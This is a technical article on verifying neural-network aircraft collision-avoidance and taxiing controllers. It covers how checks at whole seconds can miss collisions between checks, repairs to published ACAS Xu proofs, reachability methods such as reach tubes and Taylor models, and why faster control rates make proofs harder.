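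How often this happens depends on where the checks fall relative to the crossing. If every timing is equally likely, the chance that a check falls inside the crossing is the crossing time divided by the check interval. At 2,400 ft/s the crossing takes 1,000/2,400 = 0.42 s, so the share of direct hits that the checks miss is

1 − 2R/(vΔ) = 1 − 1,000/2,400 ≈ 58 per cent

Most near mid-air collisions are not direct hits. If the intruder's line passes at a distance d from the centre, its path inside the circle is 2√(R² − d²) long. A pass at 400 ft has a 600 ft path inside the circle, so a one-second check can miss it at any relative speed above 600 ft/s. A pass at 499 ft has a path of about 63 ft, so a check can miss it at almost any speed. Checks can therefore miss passes near the edge at speeds below 1,000 ft/s, where they begin to miss direct hits.

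The table shows this for a one-second check and a circle of radius R = 500 ft. For the last column, the passes are spread evenly across the width of the circle, so their average path inside it is πR/2, or 785 ft.

| Relative speed | Time inside the circle on a direct hit | Closest pass that can go unseen | Direct hits missed | All passes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 ft/s | 1.67 s | 400 ft | none | 6% |
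| 900 ft/s | 1.11 s | 218 ft | none | 16% |
| 1,200 ft/s | 0.83 s | 0 ft | 17% | 35% |
| 1,800 ft/s | 0.56 s | 0 ft | 44% | 56% |
| 2,400 ft/s | 0.42 s | 0 ft | 58% | 67% |

More frequent checks reduce the problem but never remove it. With a check every 0.4 s, no direct hit can go unseen at any speed in the prototype's range. With a check every 0.1 s, a pass as close as 485 ft can still go unseen at 2,400 ft/s. Checks this frequent would be good enough for most engineering purposes, but they would not prove that the separation never falls below 500 ft.

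### A published run recomputed

Bak and Tran's "immediate turn" collision shows how much can happen between two checks. The separation is 764.9 ft at step 58 and 309.3 ft at step 59, where the run ends. Their table of the run also gives the intruder's bearing θ and relative heading ψ, so we can work out the path in between.

The intruder flies due east, so its direction from the ownship, measured anticlockwise from east, is θ − ψ. At step 58 this is −178.03° + 11.66° = −166.37°, and at step 59 it is −50.16° + 8.66° = −41.50°. With the ownship at the origin and distances in feet, the intruder's relative positions are

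- step 58: (−743, −180)
- step 59: (232, −205)

In one second the intruder has moved by (975, −25) ft relative to the ownship. This agrees with Bak and Tran's speeds, because the intruder flies east at 1,113 ft/s and the ownship moves east at about 138 ft/s.

If p is the first position and d the movement, the aircraft are closest after a fraction −(p·d)/|d|² of the interval. Here that fraction is 0.76, and they are then about 199 ft apart. The straight-line assumption matters little, because at 140 ft/s even a strong turn bends the ownship's path by less than a foot over the second. The published figure of 309 ft is correct for the last check, but the aircraft came about 110 ft closer between checks.

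On the same straight line, the intruder is inside the danger circle from 0.29 s to 1.23 s after step 58. Those 0.94 s are slightly shorter than the check interval, so the checks could have missed this collision. Checks of the same flight at 0.25 s and 1.25 s would have found separations of 533 ft and 520 ft, and recorded both states as safe. The relative speed is 975 ft/s, just below the speed at which checks can begin to miss direct hits.

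In the second collision, where the controller turns the ownship back into the intruder's path, the trace ends before the closest approach. At the last check, the aircraft are 254 ft apart and still closing. Continuing the same calculation gives a closest approach of about 111 ft a fifth of a second later. The ownship moves only about 24 ft in that time, so no advisory could noticeably change the outcome.

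### What the check does to the two kinds of result

Checking only at intervals can miss a collision but can't produce a false one. If the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart at a check, they are that close during the run, and adding more checks can't change that. All of Bak and Tran's counterexamples therefore stand, and in at least two of them the aircraft get closer than the published separations.

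Simulations can undercount collisions. Bak and Tran designed their random simulations to match the assumptions of the proof, which suggests that they used the one-second check there too. If so, they probably missed some of the level-flight collisions. At the average speeds they report for the unsafe runs, the relative speed is about 860 to 1,130 ft/s, depending on the headings. If the passes were spread evenly across the circle, the checks would have missed 14 to 31 per cent of them. This correction is too small to change the conclusion that random simulation rarely finds these collisions.

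The proof for ownships at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s covers the speeds at which a collision can most easily fall between two checks. If both aircraft fly at 1,100 ft/s, their relative speed exceeds 1,000 ft/s whenever their headings differ by more than about 54 degrees. For such encounters, the proof rules out a separation under 500 ft at each whole second, but not a direct hit between one whole second and the next.

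The 58 per cent figure describes a single run with checks at random times, as in a simulation. It is not the share of collisions that would escape the proof, because the proof covers every permitted start, including starts that differ only in timing. Suppose that the ownship flies straight throughout and meets the intruder halfway between two checks. Any state beyond 60,760 ft is a permitted start, so another run begins half a second further along the same paths. If the networks give the same advisories in that run, one of its checks falls exactly at the moment of collision. The backward search would have found that collision, so the proof would have failed.

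An unseen collision is therefore possible only if the change in timing also changed what the controller did. This could happen because, at 2,400 ft/s, half a second moves the intruder 1,200 ft relative to the ownship, nearly five of the 250 ft cells in the proof, so the network may receive quite different inputs. When the ownship turns, a change in timing also moves the point at which each turn begins, which shifts the rest of its path. The argument suggests that unseen collisions are less likely, but it can't replace a proof, and nobody appears to have reported a proof at these speeds. Bak and Tran could cover the time between checks by enlarging the unsafe set before the search, though this would cause more false alarms.

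A proof can also hold between checks if it leaves a large enough margin. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer also compute the reachable states only once a second, so Clavière and colleagues rightly call the method "not totally sound". But its result for Horizontal CAS, with the aircraft flying at 200 and 185 ft/s, still holds because it proves a separation of 1,046 ft rather than just 500 ft. The separation cannot shrink faster than 385 ft/s, and no moment is more than half a second from a check, so the aircraft stay at least 853 ft apart between checks.

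In the same paper, the loosest acceleration limits that pass for VerticalCAS leave a vertical separation of 101 ft when horizontal separation runs out, just above the required 100 ft. The ownship can climb or descend at up to 2,500 ft per minute, or about 42 ft/s, while the intruder flies level, so the simple bound guarantees only about 80 ft between checks. A tighter calculation might guarantee more, but the published figure doesn't show whether the separation stays above 100 ft between checks.

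### Converging altitudes

Bak and Tran's definitions leave a larger gap when the aircraft are converging vertically, because a state counts as unsafe only if the countdown τ is exactly zero. In level flight τ is zero in every state, but with converging altitudes it can be zero only in the last state of the run.

The algorithm uses the same definitions. It adds one second to τ with each step back, and it doesn't check whether the aircraft were less than 500 ft apart horizontally in those earlier states, because they still had vertical separation. The proof therefore checks horizontal separation at only one moment for converging aircraft, which account for half of the 3.7 million unsafe cells in the fast-ownship proof.

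The fast-ownship collision shows how much depends on that moment. One second before the end, the aircraft are 477.4 ft apart horizontally, but τ is 1, so they still have vertical separation and this doesn't count as a collision. They then pass at about 420 ft, still vertically separated. At the final check they are 498.5 ft apart and τ is 0, so the run violates the property. But they are already moving apart at about 270 ft/s, and they leave the danger circle less than a hundredth of a second later.

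It is reasonable to ignore the seconds before vertical separation runs out, but harder to justify ignoring the seconds afterwards, because aircraft that have lost vertical separation don't regain it at once. Julian and Kochenderfer define a near mid-air collision in VerticalCAS as separation of less than 500 ft horizontally and less than 100 ft vertically. If one aircraft descends through the other's altitude at 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft/s), they stay within 100 ft of each other vertically for eight seconds.

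Suppose two such aircraft are 10,000 ft apart horizontally when the countdown reaches zero, and are closing head-on at 2,400 ft/s. They meet 4.2 seconds later at almost the same altitude. Under Bak and Tran's definitions this run contains no unsafe state, because the aircraft were far apart at the only moment that counts. The level-flight case doesn't cover this run either. There the controller uses the networks for τ = 0 from the start, but here it used other networks during the countdown, which may have put the ownship on a different path. The proof therefore doesn't rule out such an encounter, though the example doesn't show that the networks would allow one.

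In Julian and Kochenderfer's model, the countdown τ falls to zero and stays there, and they continue to compute the reachable states and test the separation. They explain, for VerticalCAS, that the two aircraft might end up flying in the same direction at the same speed, in which case the system has to keep them apart indefinitely. For HorizontalCAS, the set of reachable states stopped changing 115 seconds after the countdown reached zero, which extends the guarantee to all later times. Their proof covers only one pair of speeds, but unlike Bak and Tran's, it covers the period after vertical separation is lost.

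Sheikhi and Bak kept the narrower definition in their 2023 benchmark. They ran a million simulations for each of its eight problems. All eight produced collisions in level flight, but six produced none with converging altitudes. The narrower definition may explain part of that difference.

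## Checking every moment between decisions

To rule out a collision between two checks, an analysis has to cover every state the aircraft pass through. There are infinitely many such states, so for each interval the analyst computes one set that contains every state during that interval and tests whether the set touches the danger circle. The chain of sets is called a reach tube, or flowpipe. If none of the sets touches the circle, the run is safe at every moment.

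The exact set is usually impossible to compute, so the sets in the chain are over-approximations. If one touches the circle, that may be a false alarm.

### Enlarging the set for one time step

Linear equations of motion, such as those in Bak and Tran's model, are the easiest case. If the motion follows dx/dt = Ax and X₀ is the set of states at the start of a step of length δ, the set at the end of the step is exactly e^(Aδ)X₀. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) distinguishes discrete-time from dense-time analysis. A discrete-time analysis, like Bak and Tran's, computes the set only at the start and end of each step. A dense-time analysis also covers the time in between, which requires enlarging, or "bloating", the set.

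The convex hull of X₀ and e^(Aδ)X₀ contains the straight line from each starting state to its end state. That would be enough if the aircraft flew straight, but the path of a turning aircraft can bulge out of the hull, so the hull needs a margin. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, use the formula

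Ω = CH(X₀, e^(Aδ)X₀ ⊕ E)

Here CH is the convex hull, ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other, and E is the margin:

E = box(Φ · box(A²X₀)), where Φ = (δ²/2)I + (δ³/6)|A| + (δ⁴/24)|A|² + …

Here "box" gives the smallest box centred on zero that contains a set, I is the identity matrix, and |A| is A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Since A²x is the second derivative of the state x, or its acceleration, the first term of the margin is half the acceleration times the time squared. The later terms allow for changes in the acceleration during the step.

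The margin therefore depends on the length of the step and on how sharply the path curves. An aircraft in a strong turn at 1,200 ft/s accelerates sideways at about 63 ft/s², so the margin is about 31 ft for a one-second step and about 0.3 ft for a tenth of a second. Both are tiny compared with the 2,400 ft that two fast aircraft can close in a second, so in this problem the hull covers nearly all of the motion between steps.

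Multiplying Ω by e^(Aδ) gives a set that covers the second interval, and repeating the multiplication covers each later interval with no further margin. Uncertain inputs such as wind make this harder, because each step then needs an allowance for the input and the allowances add up. For linear systems whose equations may change over time, *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems* (2021) gives a method whose error over a fixed period is inversely proportional to the number of steps. Several other formulas for the margin trade accuracy against computing time, so the best choice depends on the system.

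Short steps waste computation when the system is far from the unsafe region. Bjørn and colleagues prepare a range of step lengths, each double the one before, and start with the longest. If the resulting set reaches the unsafe region, the algorithm halves the step and tries again. After four steps without a reduction, it doubles the step. If the proof fails even at the shortest step, a method that used the shortest step throughout would have failed too. On a model with 578 dimensions, the proof took 971 steps and 2.57 seconds, while two fixed-step methods, at 50,000 steps, took 123 and 688 seconds. On a heat-flow model, the proof took 28 steps instead of 20,000.

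An aircraft encounter similarly has a long approach and a few critical seconds. But these benchmarks contain no controller and their matrix A never changes, whereas the ownship can receive a new turn rate every second. Bjørn and colleagues plan to extend the method to systems that switch between equations, but warn that repeating the preparation after each switch could become a bottleneck.

### Repairing the 2022 proof

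Bak and Tran's proof for fast ownships covers only whole seconds. The simplest repair is to enlarge the danger circle and run the same backward search again. In the worst case, the closest approach falls exactly halfway between two checks. At 2,400 ft/s, the intruder is then 1,200 ft along its path from the closest point at both checks. At the closest point, the line between the aircraft is at right angles to their relative motion, so a pass at 500 ft shows up at the checks as a separation of

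√(500² + 1,200²) = 1,300 ft

A search that treats every separation up to 1,300 ft as unsafe detects every straight pass within 500 ft. If the ownship is turning, adding 8 ft to the 1,300 ft threshold is enough to detect every pass within 500 ft.

The larger circle has about 6.8 times the area, so covering it with Bak and Tran's 250 ft cells takes 112 squares instead of 16. This raises the number of starting cases from 3.7 million to about 26 million. If each case took as long as before, the proof would take just under four hours instead of 32 minutes.

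False alarms are a bigger obstacle than computing time. The original property requires only 500 ft of separation, so a pass at 800 ft is acceptable. The enlarged search would trace that pass back to a permitted start and report "unsafe". An analyst could replay the run and find that the aircraft never came within 500 ft of each other, but the case would remain unproved.

Cutting each second into slices avoids most of these alarms. The formula e^(−At) gives the state at any earlier time t, so the search can start between decisions. For a collision 0.3 s after a decision, it first steps back 0.3 s using the turn rate in force at that time, then continues in whole seconds. With ten slices, no moment is more than 0.05 s from a slice boundary. The intruder moves at most 120 ft in that time, so the radius shrinks to √(500² + 120²) ≈ 514 ft. The allowance for the turn is less than 0.1 ft.

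Every slice needs its own set of starting cases, but each set is smaller because the circle is smaller. For n slices at 2,400 ft/s, the number of cases grows by a factor of about n + 5.76/n. The last column of the table assumes that passes are spread evenly across the enlarged circle.

| Slices per second | Danger radius | Starting cases, relative to the original | Flagged passes that are harmless |
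|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 ft | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 781 ft | 4.9 | 36% |
| 3 | 640 ft | 4.9 | 22% |
| 5 | 555 ft | 6.2 | 10% |
| 10 | 514 ft | 10.6 | 3% |

Two or three slices need fewer cases than the single large circle and produce fewer false alarms. Ten slices almost eliminate false alarms but need about 39 million cases, which would take between five and six hours to check at the original rate.

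The radius can also vary between cases. Each starting case covers only a narrow range of speeds and headings, so the analyst knows the relative speed in advance. In the fast-ownship collision that Bak and Tran describe, the separation falls from 2,060.8 to 1,786.7 ft between steps 70 and 71, and the relative speed is about 274 ft/s. At that speed, a radius of 518 ft is enough without slicing.

An alternative to slicing is to apply the bloating formula backwards from an unsafe cell. The result encloses all the states from which the aircraft would enter that cell at some moment in the following second, so the number of starting cases stays the same. But Bak and Tran describe their sets by linear constraints, and convex hulls of such sets take a lot of computation in eight dimensions. Slicing needs only operations that their program already performs.

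It is unknown whether the repaired proof would succeed. Even if it did, it would cover only aircraft in level flight, because the runs with converging altitudes end as soon as vertical separation is lost. It would also still apply only to the controller with rounded inputs.

### One control period, fully enclosed

Forward methods don't need rounding, but they have to bound the network's possible outputs over a whole set of states. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, by Clavière and colleagues, applies such a method to the five ACAS Xu networks for level flight. Their equations describe the intruder's position as seen from the turning ownship, which makes the motion nonlinear, so a matrix exponential no longer solves them. The method handles one control period as follows.

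1. Enclose the state. The analysis starts from a box, which gives a range for the intruder's relative position, its relative heading and both speeds. It also records the turn command in force.
2. Bound the network's output. The command in force determines which network runs. Interval arithmetic turns the box into ranges of distance and bearing, and a tool called ReluVal computes a range for each of the five scores. An advisory drops out if its lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of another advisory. The rest remain possible.
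3. Hold the command in force for one second.
4. Integrate the motion over that second in ten sub-steps. For each, compute a box that contains every state during the sub-step and a tighter box for its end.
5. Test all ten of the larger boxes against the 500 ft circle.
6. Pair the final box with each advisory that step 2 left possible, and repeat from step 1 for each pair.

Step 4 uses validated integration, which is numerical integration that also bounds its own error. The software first guesses a range that will contain every path during the sub-step. Suppose the intruder is 8,000 ft away and the guess is that the distance will stay between 7,850 and 8,000 ft for a sub-step of a tenth of a second. If the closing speed is between 0 and 1,300 ft/s everywhere in that range, the distance can fall by at most 130 ft, to 7,870 ft. This is inside the guessed range, so no path leaves the range during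 the sub-step. If the result were outside the range, the software would try a wider guess. Once it has a range that holds for the whole sub-step, it uses a standard integration formula and a bound on that formula's error to compute a tighter box for the end of the sub-step.

In their model, Clavière and colleagues allow the network up to one full period to compute its answer, so an advisory based on the state at one decision point takes effect at the next. In Bak and Tran's model, the advisory takes effect immediately.

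The experiment starts when the ownship first detects the intruder, 8,000 ft away. The ownship flies at exactly 700 ft/s and the intruder at exactly 600 ft/s. The intruder may appear anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 ft around the ownship and fly in any direction that takes it inside. Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which makes 198,764 starting boxes. They followed each box for up to 20 seconds, or until the intruder had left the circle. When a box failed, they split it into eight smaller ones and tried again, splitting up to twice.

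The analysis took about 12 days on a machine with two 12-core processors and proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the starts. Coverage was lowest, at around 75 per cent, when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and was between 85 and 100 per cent elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins outside the set of starts proved safe.

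The remaining 9.7 per cent may contain real collisions, false alarms or both, since the method doesn't search for actual unsafe runs. At least a few of the collisions are real. The first advisory takes effect only after one second, and if the intruder starts straight ahead on an exactly opposite course, the aircraft pass about 485 ft apart even if the ownship then holds a strong turn. No controller could satisfy the property from that start. Without the delay, the same turn would keep the aircraft well over 500 ft apart. But such starts are a tiny fraction of the total and explain little of the 9.7 per cent.

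### Why the proved start sets are small

The 12-day analysis covered one pair of speeds. The prototype's speed range contains 528 pairs if each aircraft's speed is known to within 50 ft/s, so at the same rate the full range would take about 17 years on that machine. Wider speed ranges would also make each box harder to prove safe, and starting at 60,760 ft would add more arcs and many more seconds of flight to analyse.

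Part of the difficulty comes from using boxes aligned with the axes to enclose the intruder's possible positions. When the ownship turns, these positions rotate around it, and the analysis has to put a new, larger box around the rotated one. With a strong turn of 3 degrees, a square box becomes about 5 per cent wider. If this happens once a second, the box grows to 2.7 times its original width in 20 seconds and to about 20 times in a minute, although the true set of positions has only rotated. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

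At each decision, a box may contain states for which the network gives different advisories, and the analysis then has to follow each advisory. With five possible advisories, 20 decisions could produce up to 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. Clavière and colleagues limit this growth by keeping at most five boxes at each decision point. When there are more, the program replaces the two closest boxes that have the same advisory with one box that contains both. The merged box also contains the space between them, which the system might never enter.

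A wider box leaves more advisories possible, and the extra advisories lead to more merging, which widens the boxes further. Starting with smaller boxes delays this, so Clavière and colleagues used many small boxes, and other forward analyses of these networks allowed only a few hundred or a few thousand feet of uncertainty around chosen encounters.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model reduces the wrapping effect by storing more than a range for each variable. It describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state and the time, plus an interval that bounds the error:

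x = p(z) + r, with r in I

Here z is the starting state, scaled to a standard box, together with the time. Rotating the set changes the polynomial's coefficients, so the analysis doesn't need a new box around the result at every step. Wrapping affects only the error interval I.

To extend the model over a short step, the software substitutes it into the equation of motion and integrates, which gives a more accurate polynomial. After repeating this a few times, it adds a trial error interval to the polynomial and runs the same calculation on both. If the resulting error interval lies inside the trial one, the enclosure is valid for the whole step. This is the same kind of test as the one for boxes above, but the interval has to cover only the polynomial's error.

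Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, combine Taylor models with a way to bound neural networks called CROWN. For all inputs in a given box, CROWN finds two linear functions that enclose the network's output:

Wx + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ Wx + b₂

If both functions have the same slope W, they form a linear Taylor model. The bound on the controller then remains a formula in the starting state, and the analysis can use it directly in the equations of motion. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that combined the two techniques, such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically converted the state to plain intervals before bounding the network, which discarded the link between the state and the control. Shen and Chou's program, DiffReach, holds the control constant between decisions by treating it as an extra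 state variable whose rate of change is zero.

DiffReach runs on a graphics processor and handles many starting sets at once. In a test on the equations of motion of a four-rotor drone, it computed an enclosure in 0.0021 seconds. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the enclosure's volume from 91.94 to 27.56 and raised the time only to 0.0048 seconds. The competing interval-based tool immrax was slightly faster but gave much looser enclosures, which had infinite volume in up to 95 per cent of cases.

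The method also works with many more variables than the ACAS Xu model has. Shen and Chou tested it on a group of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables and an uncertainty of 0.05 in each starting position and velocity. Enclosing 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each took about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as large as the region that 100,000 random simulations reached. Since simulations can miss extreme states, the true excess is probably smaller.

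The results were looser for a robot arm with ten joints. The enclosure of the arm tip's position was 0.84 wide in one direction and 1.23 in the other, while the simulations spanned 0.48 and 0.63. Even using 512 pieces reduced the enclosure's widths only to 0.74 and 0.90.

These run times don't carry over directly to ACAS Xu. The controllers in these experiments produce continuous commands, which a linear bound describes well. An ACAS Xu network produces five scores, and the aircraft's turn rate jumps when a different score becomes the lowest. An analysis with Taylor models would still have to follow a separate branch for each possible advisory. Shen and Chou list abruptly switching systems as a remaining challenge. The 2026 closed-loop competition gives little guidance either, because its aircraft example is the much smaller VerticalCAS.

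Long runs remain hard to enclose tightly even with continuous commands. For a quadrotor under a neural controller, the enclosures in Shen and Chou's basic test had a median volume 1.86 times that of the sampled region. In runs five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, and 42 per cent of the runs had produced sets of infinite volume. Splitting the uncertainty in roll, pitch and yaw into eight pieces reduced these figures to 6.2 and 24 per cent. The ratios leave out the infinite sets, so they understate how quickly the enclosures deteriorate. Shen and Chou had also trained networks to keep their reachable sets small, and found that networks trained in the ordinary way gave much looser ones. The ACAS Xu networks had no such training, and an encounter starting at the edge of the system's range can involve more than a hundred decisions.

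## Why a faster controller can be harder to verify

An analysis of a closed loop usually loses some accuracy at each decision point, because it has to enclose every possible network output and then every possible response of the aircraft. A controller that decides ten times a second causes ten such losses per second of flight, compared with one for a controller that decides once a second. The extra decisions can make a faster controller impossible to prove safe, even though engineers generally expect it to perform better because it acts on newer measurements.

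Unlike shortening the check interval, raising the control rate produces a different controller. Most verification methods then have to work through more decisions to cover the same length of time.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

The main example comes from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (this is not the Katz of *Reluplex*). A neural network steers a taxiing aircraft along the middle of a runway, using images from a camera on the right wing. The state consists of the distance p from the centre line and the angle θ between the aircraft's heading and the runway. They change at the rates

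dp/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ

where v is the speed (5 m/s), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m) and φ is the steering angle. The network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a command: φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with p in metres and the angles in degrees.

A proof has to cover every runway image the camera might capture, but nobody can write down that full set. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a generator, to produce a plausible image for any given state. Two extra inputs vary details such as the position of the painted dashes. Together, the generator and controller form one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and existing tools can bound its output. The resulting proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The team trained the generator on 10,000 images from one 200-metre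 stretch of runway in a flight simulator, and left other weather and times of day to future work.

They divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and 0.47 degrees high. For each cell, they bounded the steering command, computed the region the aircraft could reach next and marked every cell that region touched. They proved that, with a controller that acts once a second, the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centre line from most starting states. From any start within 10 m and 10 degrees of the centre line, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

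### How short steps inflate the reachable set

Marking whole cells is an over-approximation, because the model then allows the aircraft to be anywhere in a marked cell. Unlike state rounding, it leaves the network's input unchanged, but it can add an error of almost a full cell at every step, however short the step is. This matters little over a one-second step, when the aircraft may cross several cells, but over a hundredth of a second the error is much larger than the actual movement.

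Suppose the aircraft points 5 degrees away from the centre line. In a hundredth of a second it drifts less than half a centimetre sideways. If it started at the edge of a cell, it is now in the next one, and the analysis marks that whole cell as reachable. The next step can start from the far edge of that cell, so the modelled aircraft can move 17 cm sideways every hundredth of a second, or 17 m/s. Steering doesn't prevent this, because the heading changes by only a fraction of a cell in each step and the model can keep the heading in the same cell. The modelled aircraft can get from the centre line to the edge of the runway in about 0.6 seconds. A real aircraft pointing 30 degrees away would need four seconds, even without steering.

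Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found the same effect in a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. When the controller made 20 decisions a second, the ordinary one-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, even where the car was far away and almost stationary, because in the model the car crept forward by one cell at each step until it hit the obstacle.

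Their remedy, called unrolling, joins several control periods into one larger network and marks cells only at the end of the last period. Even with three periods joined, the control rate made a large difference:

| Control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 cells | 2,669 cells | 38.7% |
| 10 Hz | 3,521 cells | 5,739 cells | 7.4% |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 cells | 6,035 cells | 3.5% |

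The slower controllers perform slightly worse in simulation, with 1.7 per cent more unsafe cells at 10 Hz than at 20 Hz, and 4.4 per cent more at 5 Hz. Yet the number of cells proved safe more than doubles as the sampling rate falls, so the worst of the three controllers has the largest proved region.

Unrolling, or analysing several control periods together, increases computing time. At 10 Hz, the braking analysis took about 125 hours of graphics-processor time when it handled one period at a time and 374 hours when it joined three. For the taxiing aircraft, joining two periods reduced the region where the aircraft finally settles from 383 cells to 240, but increased computing time from 51 hours to 3,955.

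### Replacing the network with a linear law

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues took the control rate to its limit and analysed a taxiing controller that updates its command continuously. Reachability tools work on differential equations and network verifiers work on single executions, so neither kind of tool can analyse such a loop alone. Their method replaces the network in each of the 16,384 cells with a simple formula:

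1. Simulate the aircraft from random points in the cell for one time step. Draw a region around all the start and end points, with some room to spare.
2. Fit a linear law, φ ≈ ap + bθ + c, to the network's commands in that region.
3. Find the largest differences above and below between the network's command and the law. These give an error band.
4. Put the law into the equations of motion and let the error take any value in the band at every moment. A reachability tool, CORA, then encloses the whole path as a flowpipe.
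5. Check that the path stays inside the region, because the law and its band apply only there. If it leaves, enlarge the region and repeat from step 2.
6. Record which cells the aircraft can be in at the end of the time step.

These records form a graph of possible moves between cells. A backward search from the cells off the runway finds every cell that might lead there, and the remaining cells are safe indefinitely. The time step is used only in the analysis, so its length no longer depends on how often the controller acts.

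For comparison, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues ran a version of the program in which the controller acts at a fixed rate. The table gives the share of the state space from which each analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway.

| Controller | Share verified |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with error bands 10% wider | 83% |

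The other cells are undecided, and some of them are dangerous at any control rate. For example, an aircraft 9 m from the centre line and pointing 30 degrees outwards reaches the edge in about half a second, and it can turn back by only about 10 degrees in that time.

However, the fall to zero comes from the verification method. If we assume perfect estimates and small angles, the equations above show that a deviation from the centre line shrinks by about 23 per cent a second at 1 Hz and about 20 per cent a second under continuous control. The aircraft responds so slowly that the control rate hardly affects its motion. At 100 Hz, the controller behaves almost exactly like the continuous one, yet the fixed-rate analysis can't verify the controller even when the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

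The continuous analysis still verifies five or six percentage points less than the analyses at 1 and 2 Hz. The controllers behave very similarly, so the difference probably comes from the linear laws and their error bands. The method therefore helps at high control rates, but a slow controller is still easier to verify.

### The unconfirmed error bands

The guarantee depends on the error bands, which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found by sampling, so the network's command could lie outside the band between samples. They tried to rule this out with two network verifiers, α-β-CROWN and nnenum, which could neither confirm nor refute the band in about 80 per cent of cells, or roughly 13,000. Most of the α-β-CROWN runs failed to finish even with a 12-hour limit, and most of the nnenum runs ended in errors. The researchers suspect this happened because the limits here change with the input, whereas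 the tools normally check a network's output against fixed limits.

When the verifiers reached an answer, they confirmed most of the bands but refuted a few, finding commands that exceeded the band by about 5 per cent. The 84 per cent result therefore depends partly on bands known to be wrong. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues widened all the bands by 10 per cent and repeated the analysis, which gave 83 per cent.

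The small drop shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact width of the bands. But the verifiers may have succeeded mainly in cells where the network is simple, and the errors could be larger elsewhere. One wrong band can also invalidate the proof for many other cells, since a run may pass through dozens of cells on its way to the centre line. The 83 per cent is a guarantee only if all the widened bands are correct.

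The fixed-rate figures in the table have the same weakness because they use the same sampled bands. Katz, Corso and colleagues avoided it in their original 1 Hz proof by using a verification algorithm to bound the command in every cell.

### A proof for one period does not cover a shorter one

A controller verified at a slow rate may fail verification at a faster one, even though the faster controller can do everything the slow one can and react sooner. In *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) show why with an example that has no neural network. An object moves on a line, and its position, speed and acceleration must all stay between −10 and 10. For a given control period, they compute all the states from which some sequence of commands keeps the object within these limits at every decision point. The set for a period of 1.5 seconds contains states that are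 missing from the set for 0.5 seconds.

For example, suppose the object is at position 9 and moving outwards at speed 6. After 1.5 seconds at an acceleration of −8, it is back at position 9, moving inwards at speed 6, so a check every 1.5 seconds finds nothing wrong. But half a second after the start it was at position 11, and even the strongest permitted braking would have left it at 10.75. The state counts as safe for the longer period only because the analysis does not cover the motion between checks.

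Schutz and colleagues solve this problem by keeping the short check interval and changing only how long the controller must hold each command. When the check interval is fixed, any state that is safe for a controller that must hold its command longer is also safe for one that may change it sooner. They also give a version with margins for motion between checks and for model errors.

Their result shows that safe commands exist, but a particular network may not output them. A network verified at 1 Hz needs a separate proof at 2 Hz, because it makes an extra decision halfway through each second, in a state where the first proof did not cover its output. If the command changes there, the aircraft follows a path that the slower system never takes. The ACAS Xu networks add a complication because they take the previous advisory as an input, and at 2 Hz that advisory is only half a second old.

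### Jitter, late answers and missed deadlines

Real controllers don't act at perfectly regular intervals either. Other programs compete for the processor, and a network may take longer on some inputs than on others. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives a condition for finishing on time:

C + B + J < D ≤ T

Suppose that a controller's computation, input and output together take at most 30 milliseconds, other tasks delay it by at most 10 milliseconds, and its starting time varies by at most 5 milliseconds. The total of 45 milliseconds fits into the 50-millisecond period of a 20 Hz controller, but not into the 10-millisecond period of a 100 Hz controller.

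Software can hide variations in computing time by releasing every answer at a fixed moment, such as the next decision point in Clavière and colleagues' model. This lengthens the delay, and if an answer still isn't ready by then, the old command usually stays in force for another period. Two fast aircraft under ACAS Xu could close another 2,400 ft before the advisory changes. *Weakly-hard* constraints limit how often deadlines may be missed, for example to once in any five periods. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) analyses such patterns for linear systems, including different ways of handling the late computation.

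Small irregularities in the sampling period, known as jitter, can also make a control loop unstable. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (Schwarzmann and Lunze, 2026) describes a loop that is stable if every period is 15 per cent too long or every period is 15 per cent too short, but diverges when long and short periods alternate. To see how this can happen, suppose a long period turns a pair of errors (a, b) into (2b, 0.1a), and a short period turns it into (0.1b, 2a). Two long periods give (0.2a, 0.2b), and so do two short ones, so the errors shrink. A long period followed by a short one gives (0.01a, 4b), which quadruples the second error. Testing a controller only at a constant longest period and a constant shortest period therefore doesn't show that it is stable when the period varies.

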